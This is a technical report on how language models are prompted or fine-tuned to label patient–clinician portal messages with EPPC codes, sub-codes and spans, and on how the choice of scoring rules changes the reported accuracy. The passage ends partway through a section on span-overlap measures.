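# Validating language models that code patient–clinician messages: codes, sub-codes, spans and accuracy targets

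## What is coded in messages between patients and clinicians

A patient portal is a secure website or app through which patients read their records, request appointments and exchange written messages with clinic staff. Researchers who study health communication code these messages, which means they read each one and attach labels from a fixed list. For example, they might label "I've had a rash since Tuesday" as giving information about a symptom. A codebook contains the written definitions and rules for the labels, and the person who applies it is a coder. Because coding by hand is slow, research groups have begun to train large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to do it, and they publish scores for how closely the models' labels match those of people. The value of such a score depends first on what the labels are and how researchers count a match.

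### Why researchers code messages

For years, researchers mainly counted the messages each patient sent and related that number to blood pressure or blood sugar, with mixed results. *Associations Between Patient Health Outcomes and Secure Message Content* (Heisey-Grove, McClelland and colleagues, 2020) examined content instead, coding 14,394 messages written by patients with diabetes, hypertension or both and by the staff who answered them. Patients whose messages contained a larger share of information seeking had larger falls in A1C, a measure of average blood sugar, while encouragement from staff was associated with rises. These associations don't establish cause, since staff may simply encourage patients who are doing badly. The team also ran separate regressions for every label and outcome, so chance alone would produce a few associations. Coding turns message content into variables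 for a statistical model, so every mislabelled message affects the estimate.

Health systems have their own reasons for coding messages. In *Defining and Assessing Empathic Communication in Patient Portal Secure Messages*, Shetty, Gregor and colleagues (2026) coded messages at Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania, for openings to which a clinician could respond with empathy: statements of emotion, progress or difficulty. Of 1,100 patient messages, 576 contained such an opening. Clinicians sent 483 replies to those messages, and 64 (13.2%) expressed empathy. A manager might well want to follow that percentage by clinic or by month, but the 1,100 messages came from a pool of 2.2 million, so the coders had read about one in 2,000.

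Samah Fodeh's group at Yale, whose work appears most often in the rest of this report, came to the subject through cancer care. Many patients now take chemotherapy pills at home, and misunderstandings about doses and side effects are one reason patients stop taking them. In *EPPCMINERBEN*, Fodeh, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that coded messages could reveal unmet needs and help clinicians decide which messages to answer first. They did not test either claim.

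### From recorded visits to written messages

Coding of patient–clinician communication began with spoken conversation. Debra Roter developed the Roter Interaction Analysis System (RIAS) in 1977 for medical visits, and coders apply it to audio or video recordings. According to EACH, an international association for communication in healthcare, the coder divides the talk into statements that each convey one complete thought. A statement may be a single word or a simple sentence, and coders often split a compound sentence at the conjunction. The coder then assigns each statement one of 40 categories, most of which exist for both clinician and patient. Some categories cover the task of the visit, such as questions about physical health, and others cover feelings and the relationship, such as expressions of concern.

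Researchers usually combine the resulting counts. In *Parent Race and Communication During Elective Pediatric Surgery Consultations*, for example, a patient-centeredness ratio divides the count of psychosocial questions, psychosocial information and emotionally responsive statements by the count of talk such as the clinician's clinical questions. A coder who confuses the two kinds of talk changes both the numerator and the denominator.

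Many teams have altered RIAS to suit their own setting. Martinez-Pereira, Badola and colleagues (2026), in *Modifications to the Roter Interaction Analysis System (RIAS) coding scheme*, reviewed 27 studies that used altered versions and counted 159 new codes. Ten of the studies gave no reason for the change, and only two reported testing the altered codebook before using it. Two studies that used RIAS may therefore have measured rather different things, and the same caution applies to any codebook based on it.

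Coding schemes also had to change for written messages. *Can e-mail messages between patients and physicians be patient-centered?* (Roter, Larson and colleagues, 2008) had already moved from studying visits to studying e-mail. Messages lack tone of voice and posture, so when Shetty and colleagues adapted a different visit scheme, which coded empathy, they dropped a level that depended on nonverbal behaviour. They also used cues specific to text, treating sentences in capitals, exclamation marks and the word "ugh" as signs of frustration. Coders can also read too much into text. *Patient Centeredness in Electronic Communication* describes some care-team messages that seemed friendly or reassuring and many others that seemed hurried, but warns that these labels do not settle whether a message was patient-centered.

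### The EPPC codebook

The Yale group's scheme is the electronic patient-provider communication (EPPC) codebook. Raisa, Alpert and colleagues (2023) took an early step towards it in *Identifying the mechanisms of patient-centred communication in secure messages*, annotating 199 messages by hand. The EPPC codebook is inspired by the RIAS manual and has nine codes, which are broad categories of communication behaviour. Each code has several sub-codes, which are finer categories.

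| Code | What the writer is doing | Some of its sub-codes |
|---|---|---|
| Information giving | Supplying facts or instructions | Symptoms, drugs, diagnostics, appointments |
| Information seeking | Asking for facts | Symptoms, drugs, diagnostics, appointments |
| Information giving, social determinants | Describing money, housing or access to care | Economic stability, health care access and quality |
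| Information seeking, social determinants | Asking about the same matters | Economic stability, health care access and quality |
| Partnership, patient | Taking part in care and tending the relationship | Active participation, stating preferences, salutation, gratitude, sign-off |
| Partnership, provider | Drawing the patient in and tending the relationship | Inviting collaboration, checking understanding, salutation, sign-off |
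| Shared decision-making, patient | Weighing or agreeing to a choice | Exploring options, seeking approval, approving a decision |
| Shared decision-making, provider | Opening a choice to the patient | Sharing options, encouraging questions, summarizing |
| Socioemotional communication and empathy | Expressing or answering feelings | Concern, reassurance, sadness or fear, acknowledging an error |

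For each code and sub-code, the coder also marks a span, the words in the message that support the label. A complete annotation is a triplet $(c, u, e)$, where $c$ is a code, $u$ is a sub-code valid under $c$, and $e$ is a span copied from the message. The span lets a second reader see why the coder chose the label.

EPPC coding is looser than RIAS coding, in which the coder first fixes the units and then gives each exactly one category. EPPC has no fixed units, so labels can apply to overlapping words, and coders don't know in advance how many triplets a message will yield.

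To build the corpus, Fodeh and colleagues labelled the first 100 messages as a team, in batches of 20, and revised the codebook as they went. Two coders then labelled each message thread independently, and an adjudicator and consensus meetings settled their disagreements. The agreed annotations are the reference standard against which the researchers score a model or another person. The first version covered 752 messages from Yale New Haven Hospital. *EPPC-CARE* (Fodeh, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) uses the current version, which has 867 messages, 34 sub-codes and 5,516 triplets, an average of 6.36 triplets per message.

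Those triplets are very unevenly spread. *EPPC-OASIS* (Fodeh, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,270 under information giving, which is 41% of the total, but only 41 triplets under information seeking about social determinants. The most common sub-code, diagnostics, occurs 629 times. Sadness or fear occurs three times in the corpus, which is too few to show whether a model can recognize it.

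### One message, fully annotated

Here is an invented message from a patient who has just started lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug:

> Hi Dr. Lee, I've been dizzy since I started lisinopril on Monday. Can I take it at night instead? I can't afford another visit this month. Thank you!

A coder could reasonably annotate it with six triplets.

| Span | Code | Sub-code |
|---|---|---|
| Hi Dr. Lee | Partnership, patient | Salutation |
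| I've been dizzy | Information giving | Symptoms |
| started lisinopril on Monday | Information giving | Drugs |
| Can I take it at night instead? | Shared decision-making, patient | Seeking approval |
| can't afford another visit | Information giving, social determinants | Economic stability |
| Thank you | Partnership, patient | Gratitude |

The first sentence alone has three labels: a greeting, a symptom and a drug. This makes the task multi-label classification, in which one text can have several labels. Unlike a program that sorts each message into a single folder, a program that codes by the EPPC scheme must determine how many labels apply as well as which ones, and it can err by assigning too few.

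A sub-code's full meaning depends on its code. "Drugs" appears under both information giving and information seeking, so a reader needs the code to tell whether the patient is reporting a medicine or asking about one. Nine codes and 34 sub-codes would allow 306 combinations, but only 52 occur in the corpus. A wrong code can also force a wrong sub-code. A coder who files the question about taking the pill at night under information seeking cannot choose "seeking approval", because that sub-code belongs to shared decision-making.

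It is also unclear whether the message from Dr. Lee's patient is a request for approval. Among the examples that Fodeh and colleagues give from real messages, "Can you please update my Medication list" counts as seeking approval, while "Do I need to do anything else?" counts as active participation, a sub-code of partnership. The patient's message resembles both and also reads as a question about a drug. "Thank you" is no easier to code, because it expresses gratitude but also closes the message, as a sign-off does. The inability to afford a visit concerns both money and access to care, and each has its own sub-code.

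Choosing a span leaves coders at least as much room for judgment as choosing a code. For the symptom, a coder might mark "dizzy", "I've been dizzy" or everything up to "lisinopril". The instructions in EPPCMinerBen call for a minimal span, a core phrase rather than the full sentence, which favours the shortest option. But the dizziness merits a doctor's attention because of its link to the new drug, so a coder could reasonably include those words. The median span in the corpus is four words long, so adding or dropping one word changes a typical span by a quarter. Coders can settle such cases by convention, and the more of the convention they write into the codebook, the more likely a newcomer is to make the same choice.

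### Counting matches and errors

Suppose a language model returns five triplets for the message, and the six above are the reference standard. Suppose also that a predicted span matches a reference span if either contains the other.

| Model's span | Model's code | Model's sub-code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi Dr. Lee | Partnership, patient | Salutation | True positive |
| I've been dizzy since I started lisinopril | Information giving | Symptoms | True positive |
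| started lisinopril on Monday | Information giving | Drugs | True positive |
| Can I take it at night instead? | Information seeking | Drugs | False positive |
| Thank you | Partnership, patient | Gratitude | True positive |

A true positive (TP) is a predicted triplet that matches one in the reference standard, and the model produced four. A false positive (FP) is a predicted triplet with no match, and the model produced one. A false negative (FN) is a reference triplet that the model failed to produce, and it missed two, the request for approval and the trouble with money. The question about the pill counts as both a false positive, for the wrong label the model gave, and a false negative, for the right label it left out.

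Precision is the share of assigned labels that are in the reference standard, and recall is the share of reference labels that the model found:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{4}{5} = 80\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{4}{6} \approx 67\%$$

F1 is their harmonic mean, which sits closer to the lower of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN} = \frac{8}{11} \approx 73\%$$

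By design, none of these formulas gives credit for labels that the model rightly withheld. A message contains many stretches of words that support no label, and if each counted as a success, a model that returned nothing would score very well.

The same output can also be scored for sub-codes alone. For some of their results in the EPPC-CARE study, Fodeh and colleagues ignore the spans and count each distinct label once per message. By that rule, the reference standard has six sub-codes and the model's output has four, because the model used "drugs" twice. All four are in the reference standard, so precision is 100%, recall is still 67%, and F1 is 80%. The wrong answer about the pill no longer counts as a false positive, because the patient did mention a drug elsewhere.

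If a stricter rule required identical spans, the overlong span for dizziness would fail, and triplet F1 would drop from 73% to 55%. On real data, the EPPC-CARE system's average triplet F1 fell by a similar amount, from 63% to 38%, when the researchers required identical boundaries.

The four correct triplets also differ in value, since two of them are courtesies. The model completely missed the money problem, which a clinic might want to know about before anything else in the message.

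The figure of 80% for sub-codes is close to the best sub-code F1 of 80.74% that Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *PVminerLLM* for a related codebook with eight codes and 26 sub-codes. *From Qualitative Text to Integrated Evidence* (2026) uses labels from the same family of models as variables in a further analysis, but does not use the spans as predictors.

An accuracy figure such as "80% for sub-codes" is meaningful only if readers know what the scorers counted and whose labels they used as the reference standard. It is unclear whether anyone can attain that figure if a competent coder, working alone from the same codebook, might file "Thank you" under a different sub-code from the reference standard. A score high enough for estimating how often patients mention their drugs may also be far too low for finding patients who cannot afford to come back.

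## Run a language model as a coder: methods and reported scores

A researcher needs the language model to write its triplets in a form that a program can read. This is usually JSON, a plain-text format with named fields, here one each for the code, the sub-code and the span. The researcher can ask for this format in a written instruction, called a prompt, or train the model on annotated messages to produce it. The Yale group has tried several variations of both methods on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The models had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

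### Prompts without examples

A zero-shot prompt describes the task and lists the labels but contains no annotated message. In the EPPCMinerBen study, Fodeh and colleagues gave 13 models one sentence at a time, along with the sentences before and after it. They first asked for the codes, then for one sub-code under each code, and then for the shortest stretch of words that supported each code and sub-code pair. The best zero-shot F1 was 64.62% for codes, 48.25% for sub-codes and 78.87% for spans, each from a different model.

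Some models probably failed because they did not keep to the required format. Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, scored zero for codes and sub-codes. It scored zero on both again when Fodeh and colleagues gave it a short prompt in the PVminerLLM study, even though its span F1 was 49%. A model that reaches that span score but gets no labels right has most likely written the labels in a form that the scoring program rejects.

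A longer prompt fixed much of this. It specified the JSON fields, listed the valid pairs of code and sub-code, gave rules for labels that coders often confuse, stated accuracy targets, and told the model to check its answer before returning it. With this prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's scores rose from zero to 50% for codes and 24% for sub-codes.

The longer prompt also reduced confusion between patient and provider codes. Either party can write "thank you", so the words alone may not show which version of a code applies. The prompt included a field for the direction of the message and rules for using it. Models mislabelled patient partnership as provider partnership in 5 cases, down from 18, and made the reverse error in 4, down from 12. A rule for telling greetings from sign-offs cut the more common error between those two codes from 24 cases to 7.

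Missed labels were harder to fix. With the long prompt and no examples, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 had a span precision of 84% but a recall of only 41%.

### Adding worked examples

A few-shot prompt includes a small number of annotated examples, usually one or two in the Yale studies. An example shows the format more clearly than a description does. In EPPCMinerBen, adding one example raised Llama-3.1-8B's score for codes from zero to 51%.

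Adding examples can also lower scores. Gemma-2-27B had the best zero-shot code score in that study, but two examples lowered it from 65% to 53%. Even Llama-3.1-8B became worse at finding spans when given examples. No general rule about how many examples to include is safe, so a team has to test different numbers on messages that it does not use for the final score.

In the PVminerLLM study, including two examples in the prompt raised the 70B model's span recall from 41% to 56%. Recall still varied widely across labels: Fodeh and colleagues report 92% for salutations but only 18% for economic stability, the sub-code for Dr. Lee's patient, who can't afford another visit. The two-shot model also still made direction errors. In one reported case, it assigned only provider codes to a patient's message.

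Prompted models also return spans that do not appear word for word in the message. The share of such spans ranged from 2% for the 70B model to 10% for a 1.5B model. A program can easily catch these errors by searching the message for each span and rejecting those it cannot find.

Separate scores for codes, sub-codes and spans can make a prompted model look more useful than it is. In the EPPC-OASIS study, Fodeh and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a few-shot prompt and measured F1 scores of 58% for codes, 44% for sub-codes and 76% for spans. F1 for complete triplets of code, sub-code and span was 16%, because the model often produced the right parts but didn't combine them correctly.

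### Fine-tuning on annotated messages

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters so that, given a prompt and a message, it is more likely to produce the coders' annotation. The Yale group computes the training error only on the annotation, so the model is not trained to reproduce the instructions. To reduce computation, the group leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small added sets of parameters, called adapters. A complete training run for an 8B model took 12 to 15 minutes.

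The effect is easiest to see where the model and the messages stay the same. These are the F1 scores of Llama-3.3-70B in the PVminerLLM study:

| Method | Codes | Sub-codes | Spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 56.92% | 25.23% | 46.19% |
| Long prompt | 62.65% | 44.79% | 55.19% |
| Long prompt, two examples | 66.95% | 51.82% | 68.88% |
| Fine-tuning | 84.18% | 81.39% | 88.24% |

(The sub-code score is slightly above the 80.74% cited earlier, because the journal version of October 2026 revised the results. It also counts 25 sub-codes, one fewer than before.)

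Compared with the two-shot prompt, fine-tuning raised recall for spans from 56% to 89% and lowered precision by less than a point. Recall for economic stability rose from 18% to 79%. Model size mattered much less after fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters beat the prompted 70B model on all three measures. On the EPPC messages, fine-tuning raised Llama-3.1-8B's triplet score from 16% to 60%, and none of the fine-tuned model's output was malformed.

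Fine-tuned models make fewer formatting mistakes but still make many coding mistakes. Fodeh and colleagues reviewed the fine-tuned 8B model's errors on 260 test messages and found at least one missing annotation in 68% of messages and at least one extra annotation in 59%. The model omitted 71% of the rare labels.

Weak results on harder labels are less visible in the averages because the easy labels are common. In the PVminerLLM test set, salutations, sign-offs and expressions of gratitude make up about 24% of all sub-codes, and the fine-tuned 70B model scores between 95% and 99% on them. Its code F1 for the provider's side of shared decision-making is 44%. For a researcher who studies how doctors offer choices to patients, that figure is a better guide than the average.

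The PVminerLLM scores may also be somewhat too high. Fodeh and colleagues split the data by message, so one patient's messages could be in both the training and test sets, which they acknowledge could inflate the scores.

### Further training after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning shows a model correct annotations but no plausible wrong ones. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) therefore trained fine-tuned models further on pairs, each containing the reference annotation and a copy with a realistic mistake. Experts supplied 40% of the pairs, based on ambiguities they had met while annotating. The team built the rest from the fine-tuned model's mistakes on a separate set of messages.

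The standard way to learn from such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better text more probable relative to the worse one. It suits chat answers, which differ throughout. Two annotations that differ in one label share nearly all of their text, so much of the adjustment goes to brackets and field names. DPO can even make the correct label less probable, as long as the wrong one drops further. TAB-PO adds a penalty to prevent this:

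$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{barrier}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{barrier}} = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{t \in G} \log p(u_t)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the DPO loss, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $G$ is the set of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the correct annotation whose probability under the model is below a chosen threshold. If $G$ is empty, the penalty is zero.

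On the PVminer data, the best TAB-PO model scored 84.97% for codes, 82.71% for sub-codes and 88.03% for spans. Across six models, Fodeh and colleagues report average gains over fine-tuning of 4.5 points for codes and 6.3 for sub-codes. The real gains are probably smaller, because the fine-tuned baseline was weak. Four of the six models also appear in the PVminerLLM study, where ordinary fine-tuning gave them higher scores than it did in the TAB-PO study. Measured against those higher scores, the average gain for the four models falls from 4.0 to 1.3 points for codes and from 6.1 to 2.5 for sub-codes. This comparison is rough because the two studies may have divided the data differently.

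EPPC-OASIS instead uses the structure of the codebook. During fine-tuning, an extra term in the loss trains the model to represent two messages similarly when their codes and sub-codes are related. For Llama-3.1-8B, this raised triplet F1 from 60.36% to 60.57%, a gain smaller than the variation between repeated training runs. The best result, 63.83%, came from Qwen2.5-32B after Fodeh and colleagues averaged the parameters of separately trained copies. Before averaging, the same model scored 61.49%, slightly below the 61.71% from ordinary fine-tuning. Fodeh and colleagues compared averaged EPPC-OASIS models with fine-tuned models that were not averaged, so averaging may account for most of the gain.

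They also tried to improve answers after training by having the model check its work or by sampling several answers and taking a vote. Checking made almost no difference to triplets. Voting lowered triplet F1 to 54%, mainly because the spans became less accurate.

### Annotating in stages

EPPC-CARE runs one fine-tuned model in three steps. In the first, the model receives the message, its direction and the three most similar messages from the training set with their spans marked, and lists candidate spans. For Dr. Lee's patient, the list might include "I've been dizzy" and "can't afford another visit". In the second step, the model can add, drop or trim spans, and gives each one a code. In the third, it takes each coded span separately and chooses a sub-code from those valid under its code. If the model has coded "can't afford another visit" as information giving about social determinants,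 it can choose economic stability as the sub-code but not symptoms.

Early mistakes can carry forward, because a wrong code in the second step rules out the right sub-code in the third. To prepare the model for faulty input, Fodeh and colleagues trained it on deliberately corrupted inputs. They removed each span from the second step's input with 20% probability and gave the third step a wrong code about 15% of the time, while keeping the correct annotation as the target.

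EPPC-CARE's triplet F1 ranged from 61.4% to 64.4% across six models, compared with 53.5% to 61.5% for fine-tuned models that wrote whole triplets at once. Recall rose by an average of 7.3 points and precision by 0.7, so staging mostly reduces missed labels. The best model missed about 35% of the reference triplets, although an independent human expert scored in the same range. The method needs 8.6 calls to the model per message instead of one, but it processed all 260 test messages in about 11 seconds on one graphics processor.

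EPPC-CARE's advantage over EPPC-OASIS is less certain. EPPC-OASIS scores 62.6% on Qwen2.5-32B in the EPPC-CARE study but 63.83% in the EPPC-OASIS study, and its scores on most of the other models are also lower in the EPPC-CARE study. Using the EPPC-OASIS study's scores, EPPC-CARE's average lead shrinks from 2.9 points to about 1.3, and its lead on Llama-3.1-8B nearly vanishes. Differences in scoring may explain part of the discrepancy between the studies, but a lead of one or two points is weak evidence that EPPC-CARE is better.

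To find out which parts of the system mattered, Fodeh and colleagues removed them one at a time from the version built on Llama-3.2-3B:

| Version | Triplet F1 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 63.49% | |
| No similar messages supplied | 62.97% | −0.52 |
| No revision of spans in the second step | 63.33% | −0.16 |
| All sub-codes offered in the third step | 59.74% | −3.75 |

The restriction to valid sub-codes is clearly the most important of the three. Without it, the staged system is less than a point better than the same model fine-tuned to write whole triplets. Adding the restriction to an ordinary fine-tuned model would not necessarily gain 3.75 points, because such a model makes few errors of this kind. In the EPPC-OASIS error analysis, only 0.6% of the fine-tuned 8B model's predictions paired a code with an invalid sub-code. A model that writes the code and sub-code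 together already keeps them consistent, and splitting the decision seems to introduce the mismatches that the restriction then prevents. The test also covers only one small model, which had presumably trained with short lists of sub-codes and may have performed badly with a long one for that reason alone.

### Why the headline scores do not form a ranking

| System | Messages | Method | Labels | Model's input | Best reported F1 |
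|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPPCMinerBen | 752, Yale | Prompts | EPPC, 9 codes | One sentence and its neighbours | Codes 67.03%, sub-codes 48.25%, spans 82.84% |
| PVminerLLM | 1,137, Yale, Texas clinics and surveys | Fine-tuning | PVminer, 8 codes | Whole message | Codes 84.18%, sub-codes 81.39%, spans 88.24% |
| EPPC-OASIS | 867, Yale | Fine-tuning with codebook structure | EPPC, 9 codes | Whole message | Triplets 63.83% |
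| EPPC-CARE | 867, Yale | Fine-tuning in stages | EPPC, 9 codes | Whole message | Triplets 64.4% |

The difference in sub-code F1 between the first two rows, 48% and 81%, can't be attributed to fine-tuning alone, because the rows differ in almost everything else as well. PVminer has its own codebook, in which care coordination is a code and information giving is not, and its corpus includes survey answers and messages from charitable clinics in Texas. The charitable-clinic messages were easier to code. The fine-tuned 70B model's sub-code F1 was 90% on them and 80% on the Yale messages.

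The amount of text given to the model at once also matters. Choosing a span is easier within a single sentence because there are fewer words to choose from. A model given the whole message can use more distant context, but it has more opportunities to leave something out. Fodeh and colleagues classified sentences in EPPCMinerBen but describe the scoring as a comparison of label sets for each message, and it is unclear how they combined the sentences.

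The three scores in the first row also come from three different models, and no single model achieved all of them. Llama-3.3-70B, which had the best code score, reached 44% for sub-codes and 79% for spans with the same two examples. The comparisons within PVminerLLM and within EPPC-OASIS are much better evidence of the effect of fine-tuning, and they show a large gain. The triplet scores in the last two rows are lower than the others because every part of a triplet must be right.

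### Other clinical text and stronger models

Sorting portal messages is usually easier than EPPC coding. Earlier programs assigned broad categories such as medical, logistical or social to a whole message, which may be enough to route it to the right staff. EPPC coding requires finding each behaviour and the words that show it, so a good sorting score is weak evidence of how well a program would do EPPC coding.

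Comments from hospital patients are a closer match, since one comment can have several topics. *Large Language Models for Patient Comments Multi-Label Classification* (Sakai, Lam and colleagues, 2024) reports an F1 of 76% for GPT-4 Turbo with no training on labelled comments. Adding examples to the prompt did not improve the score. A prompt alone can therefore work fairly well when the labels are topics that a general reader would recognize. EPPC labels often depend on what the writer is trying to do, and a model is less likely to follow the local conventions for coding this unless someone provides them.

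In diagnostic coding, a short list of candidate codes helps models considerably. *Large language models as medical code selectors* (Anjos de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models, all from early 2025 or before, on matching 437 Brazilian Portuguese phrases to a classification used in primary care, with one code per phrase. GPT-4o scored an F1 of 0.43 from memory and gained between 0.27 and 0.31 when it could choose from search results. A program that always took the first result scored higher, at 0.80, and the best model reached 0.87. EPPC-CARE's third step uses the same idea but has less to gain because there are only 34 sub-codes.

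Much stronger models exist than those the Yale group tested. In Vals AI's *MedCode* benchmark (2026), models assign diagnosis codes to 2,755 records of hospital stays and are scored against certified coders' codes. On 29 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 63.57%, while Llama 4 Maverick, a successor to the Llama models in the Yale studies, scored 36.51%. That gap suggests a leading model might well beat the scores reported for prompted models on patient messages. However, newer models are not always better coders. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.49%, below the older GPT 5.1.

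The leading models also share a weakness with the small ones. Most errors in Vals AI's test were diagnoses that the model left out, and accuracy dropped sharply for mental health and for the classification chapter that includes housing and money problems. The scores themselves don't transfer to EPPC coding, because diagnosis coding involves tens of thousands of codes and records far longer than a portal message.

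The Yale group kept patient messages on the institution's own computers, which ruled out models that run only on a company's servers. Fodeh and colleagues compared their method, TAB-PO, with 11 leading proprietary models, but on SciERC, a public collection of scientific abstracts. Their trained 70B model beat the best proprietary score on all four measures, by 2 to 16 points. A small trained model can therefore still outperform proprietary models on a task with strict labels and a fixed format. A hospital could test whether this holds for portal messages by running a current proprietary model under a suitable privacy agreement, or by removing identifying details first, as Sakai and colleagues did with their comments. It would need to score the output on the same test messages and by the same rules as the fine-tuned model's output.

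## Choose how to score codes, sub-codes and spans

Two systems can only be compared under the same scoring rules, because changing the rules can change a score more than changing the model does. When Fodeh and colleagues ran EPPC-CARE with Qwen2.5-32B on their 260 test messages, the output scored 87% for codes, 67% for sub-codes with their spans, and 53% for triplets when every label had equal weight. All three figures are correct, but they reflect different decisions about which labels to count, how to average them and how closely two spans must agree.

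### Accuracy, Hamming loss and exact-set match

Accuracy is the share of decisions that are right. In multi-label coding, each label is a separate yes-or-no decision for each message, and the right answer is usually no. The median message in the EPPC corpus has five annotations. If five of the 34 sub-codes apply to a message and a model returns none, it still gets 29 of the 34 decisions right, an accuracy of 85%.

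A second model finds four of the five sub-codes and adds two wrong ones. With these three errors, its accuracy is 91%. It codes fairly well, yet its accuracy is only six points higher than that of the first model, which does nothing. F1 is 73% for the second model and 0% for the first.

Accuracy also rises with the length of the label list. When five combinations of code and sub-code apply, an empty output scores 90% if the scorer counts the 52 combinations that occur in the corpus, and 98% if it counts all 306 possible combinations.

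Hamming loss is the share of decisions that are wrong, or one minus this kind of accuracy:

$$\text{Hamming loss} = \frac{1}{NL}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\hat{Y}_i \,\triangle\, Y_i\right|$$

Here $N$ is the number of messages, $L$ is the number of labels on the list, $Y_i$ is the reference set for message $i$, and $\hat{Y}_i$ is the model's set. The triangle denotes the labels that are in only one of the two sets. The loss is 5/34, or 15%, for the empty output and 9% for the second model. Both sound low, so a reported Hamming loss should appear next to the loss of an empty output.

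Exact-set match, at the other extreme, is the share of messages for which the model's labels are identical to the reference set. The second model gets no credit for its four correct sub-codes, so on this message it ties with the model that returned nothing. Messages with many labels are also harder to get completely right. If a model has an independent 90% chance of finding each of five labels and never adds a wrong one, it will get the whole set right only 59% of the time.

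Real systems miss more than that. Fodeh and colleagues report that EPPC-CARE, run with Qwen2.5-32B, finds 77% of the code and sub-code pairs in the test messages. If its misses were independent, it would find every pair in 28% of messages with five pairs, and any wrong pairs it added would lower the exact-set match further. Exact-set match is the relevant figure for someone who wants to accept whole messages without a human check, but it is a harsh summary of a model that gets most labels right.

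### Micro-F1 and macro-F1

F1 avoids the problem of absent labels, but the scorer still has to combine many labels into one number. Micro-F1 pools the true positives, false positives and false negatives of all labels and then applies the formula once. Macro-F1 applies the formula to each label separately and takes the plain average. Here is an invented test with two labels:

| Label | In the reference | Found | Wrongly added | F1 |
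|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salutation | 100 | 98 | 2 | 98% |
| Economic stability | 10 | 2 | 0 | 33% |

Pooling gives 100 true positives, 2 false positives and 10 false negatives, for a micro-F1 of 94%. Macro-F1 is 66%. The model misses eight of the ten patients with money problems, but this barely lowers micro-F1 because greetings are ten times as common.

The Yale group mainly reports micro-F1. With Qwen2.5-32B, EPPC-CARE's triplet micro-F1 is 64.4% and its macro-F1 is 52.9%, so the system is clearly weaker on rarer behaviours. The macro figure covers the 48 combinations of code and sub-code that appear in the test set's reference labels. Four more occur elsewhere in the corpus, and wrongly adding one of those four does not lower a model's macro-F1.

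The choice of average can change which system scores highest. With Mistral-Small-24B, EPPC-CARE has the best triplet micro-F1, at 64.0%, against 61.9% for EPPC-OASIS and 60.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. By macro-F1, EPPC-CARE comes last at 50.1%, behind EPPC-OASIS at 51.7% and fine-tuning at 50.5%. With the other five models, EPPC-CARE leads on both averages. The Mistral result is weak evidence against EPPC-CARE, because each combination counts for 2.1 points of macro-F1 and some have very few test examples, so one or two messages could account for the difference. Macro-F1 is therefore best read together with the score and number of test examples for each label.

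### What counts as one label

Before computing any of these averages, the scorer must decide where one label ends and the next begins. Suppose a patient writes, "I've been dizzy since Monday. I also have a headache and a dry cough." The reference has three spans with the sub-code "symptoms", and the model labels only the one about dizziness.

| Unit of scoring | "Symptoms" labels in the reference | Found | F1 |
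|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| Sentence | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| Message | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Scoring by message suits a researcher who wants to know which patients report symptoms. It reveals nothing about whether the model can count them.

In the PVminerLLM study, Fodeh and colleagues score codes and sub-codes by message. For sub-codes, with $y_i$ as the reference set for message $i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ as the predicted set, they compute

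$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_i |\hat{y}_i \cap y_i|}{\sum_i |\hat{y}_i|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_i |\hat{y}_i \cap y_i|}{\sum_i |y_i|}$$

A set contains each label once, so a second or third symptom in the same message doesn't change the score. The sets also leave out the code each sub-code belongs to. PVminer uses "salutation" for both patients and providers, so a model that attributes a patient's greeting to the provider still gets the sub-code right.

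Joint scoring removes that leniency by requiring the code and the sub-code to match as a pair. In the message to Dr. Lee, the wrong label for the question about the pill did not count against the model when only sub-codes were scored. Joint scoring counts it as a false positive again, and F1 drops from 80% to 73%.

The difference between the two methods depends heavily on the system. In the EPPC-OASIS study, Llama-3.1-8B with few-shot prompting scored 44% for sub-codes alone but only 27% for pairs. After fine-tuning, it scored 78% and 75%. Scoring sub-codes alone therefore inflates the result far more for a prompted model than for a fine-tuned one, and so understates the benefit of fine-tuning.

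The task format can also limit the score. The EPPCMinerBen procedure of Fodeh and colleagues allows one sub-code per code in each sentence. "I've been dizzy since I started lisinopril on Monday" gives information about both a symptom and a drug, so a model that follows the procedure has to leave one out and can't reach full recall if the reference contains both. The procedure also defines the sub-code output as a pair, so the best sub-code F1 of 48% may already be a joint score, unlike the 81% in the PVminerLLM study.

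The EPPC-CARE results show how far these decisions move the figures for a single system. All of the following come from the version built on Qwen2.5-32B and the same test messages:

| What must match | Unit | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Message | 87.06% | |
| Sub-code | Message | 80.51% | |
| Code and sub-code | Message | 77.33% | |
| Span | Annotation | 86.08% | |
| Code and span | Annotation | 70.50% | 59.02% |
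| Sub-code and span | Annotation | 67.04% | 53.03% |
| Code, sub-code and span | Annotation | 64.40% | 52.93% |

A report could honestly give this system's sub-code F1 as 81%, 67% or 53%. The score drops from 81% to 67% when the scorer both requires a matching span and counts repeated labels separately.

### When two spans match

The strictest rule for spans is exact match, which requires the same words from first to last. Most researchers consider this too strict for text that has no natural boundaries, and they use a measure of overlap instead. Token Jaccard overlap is the number of words two spans share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two together:

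$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

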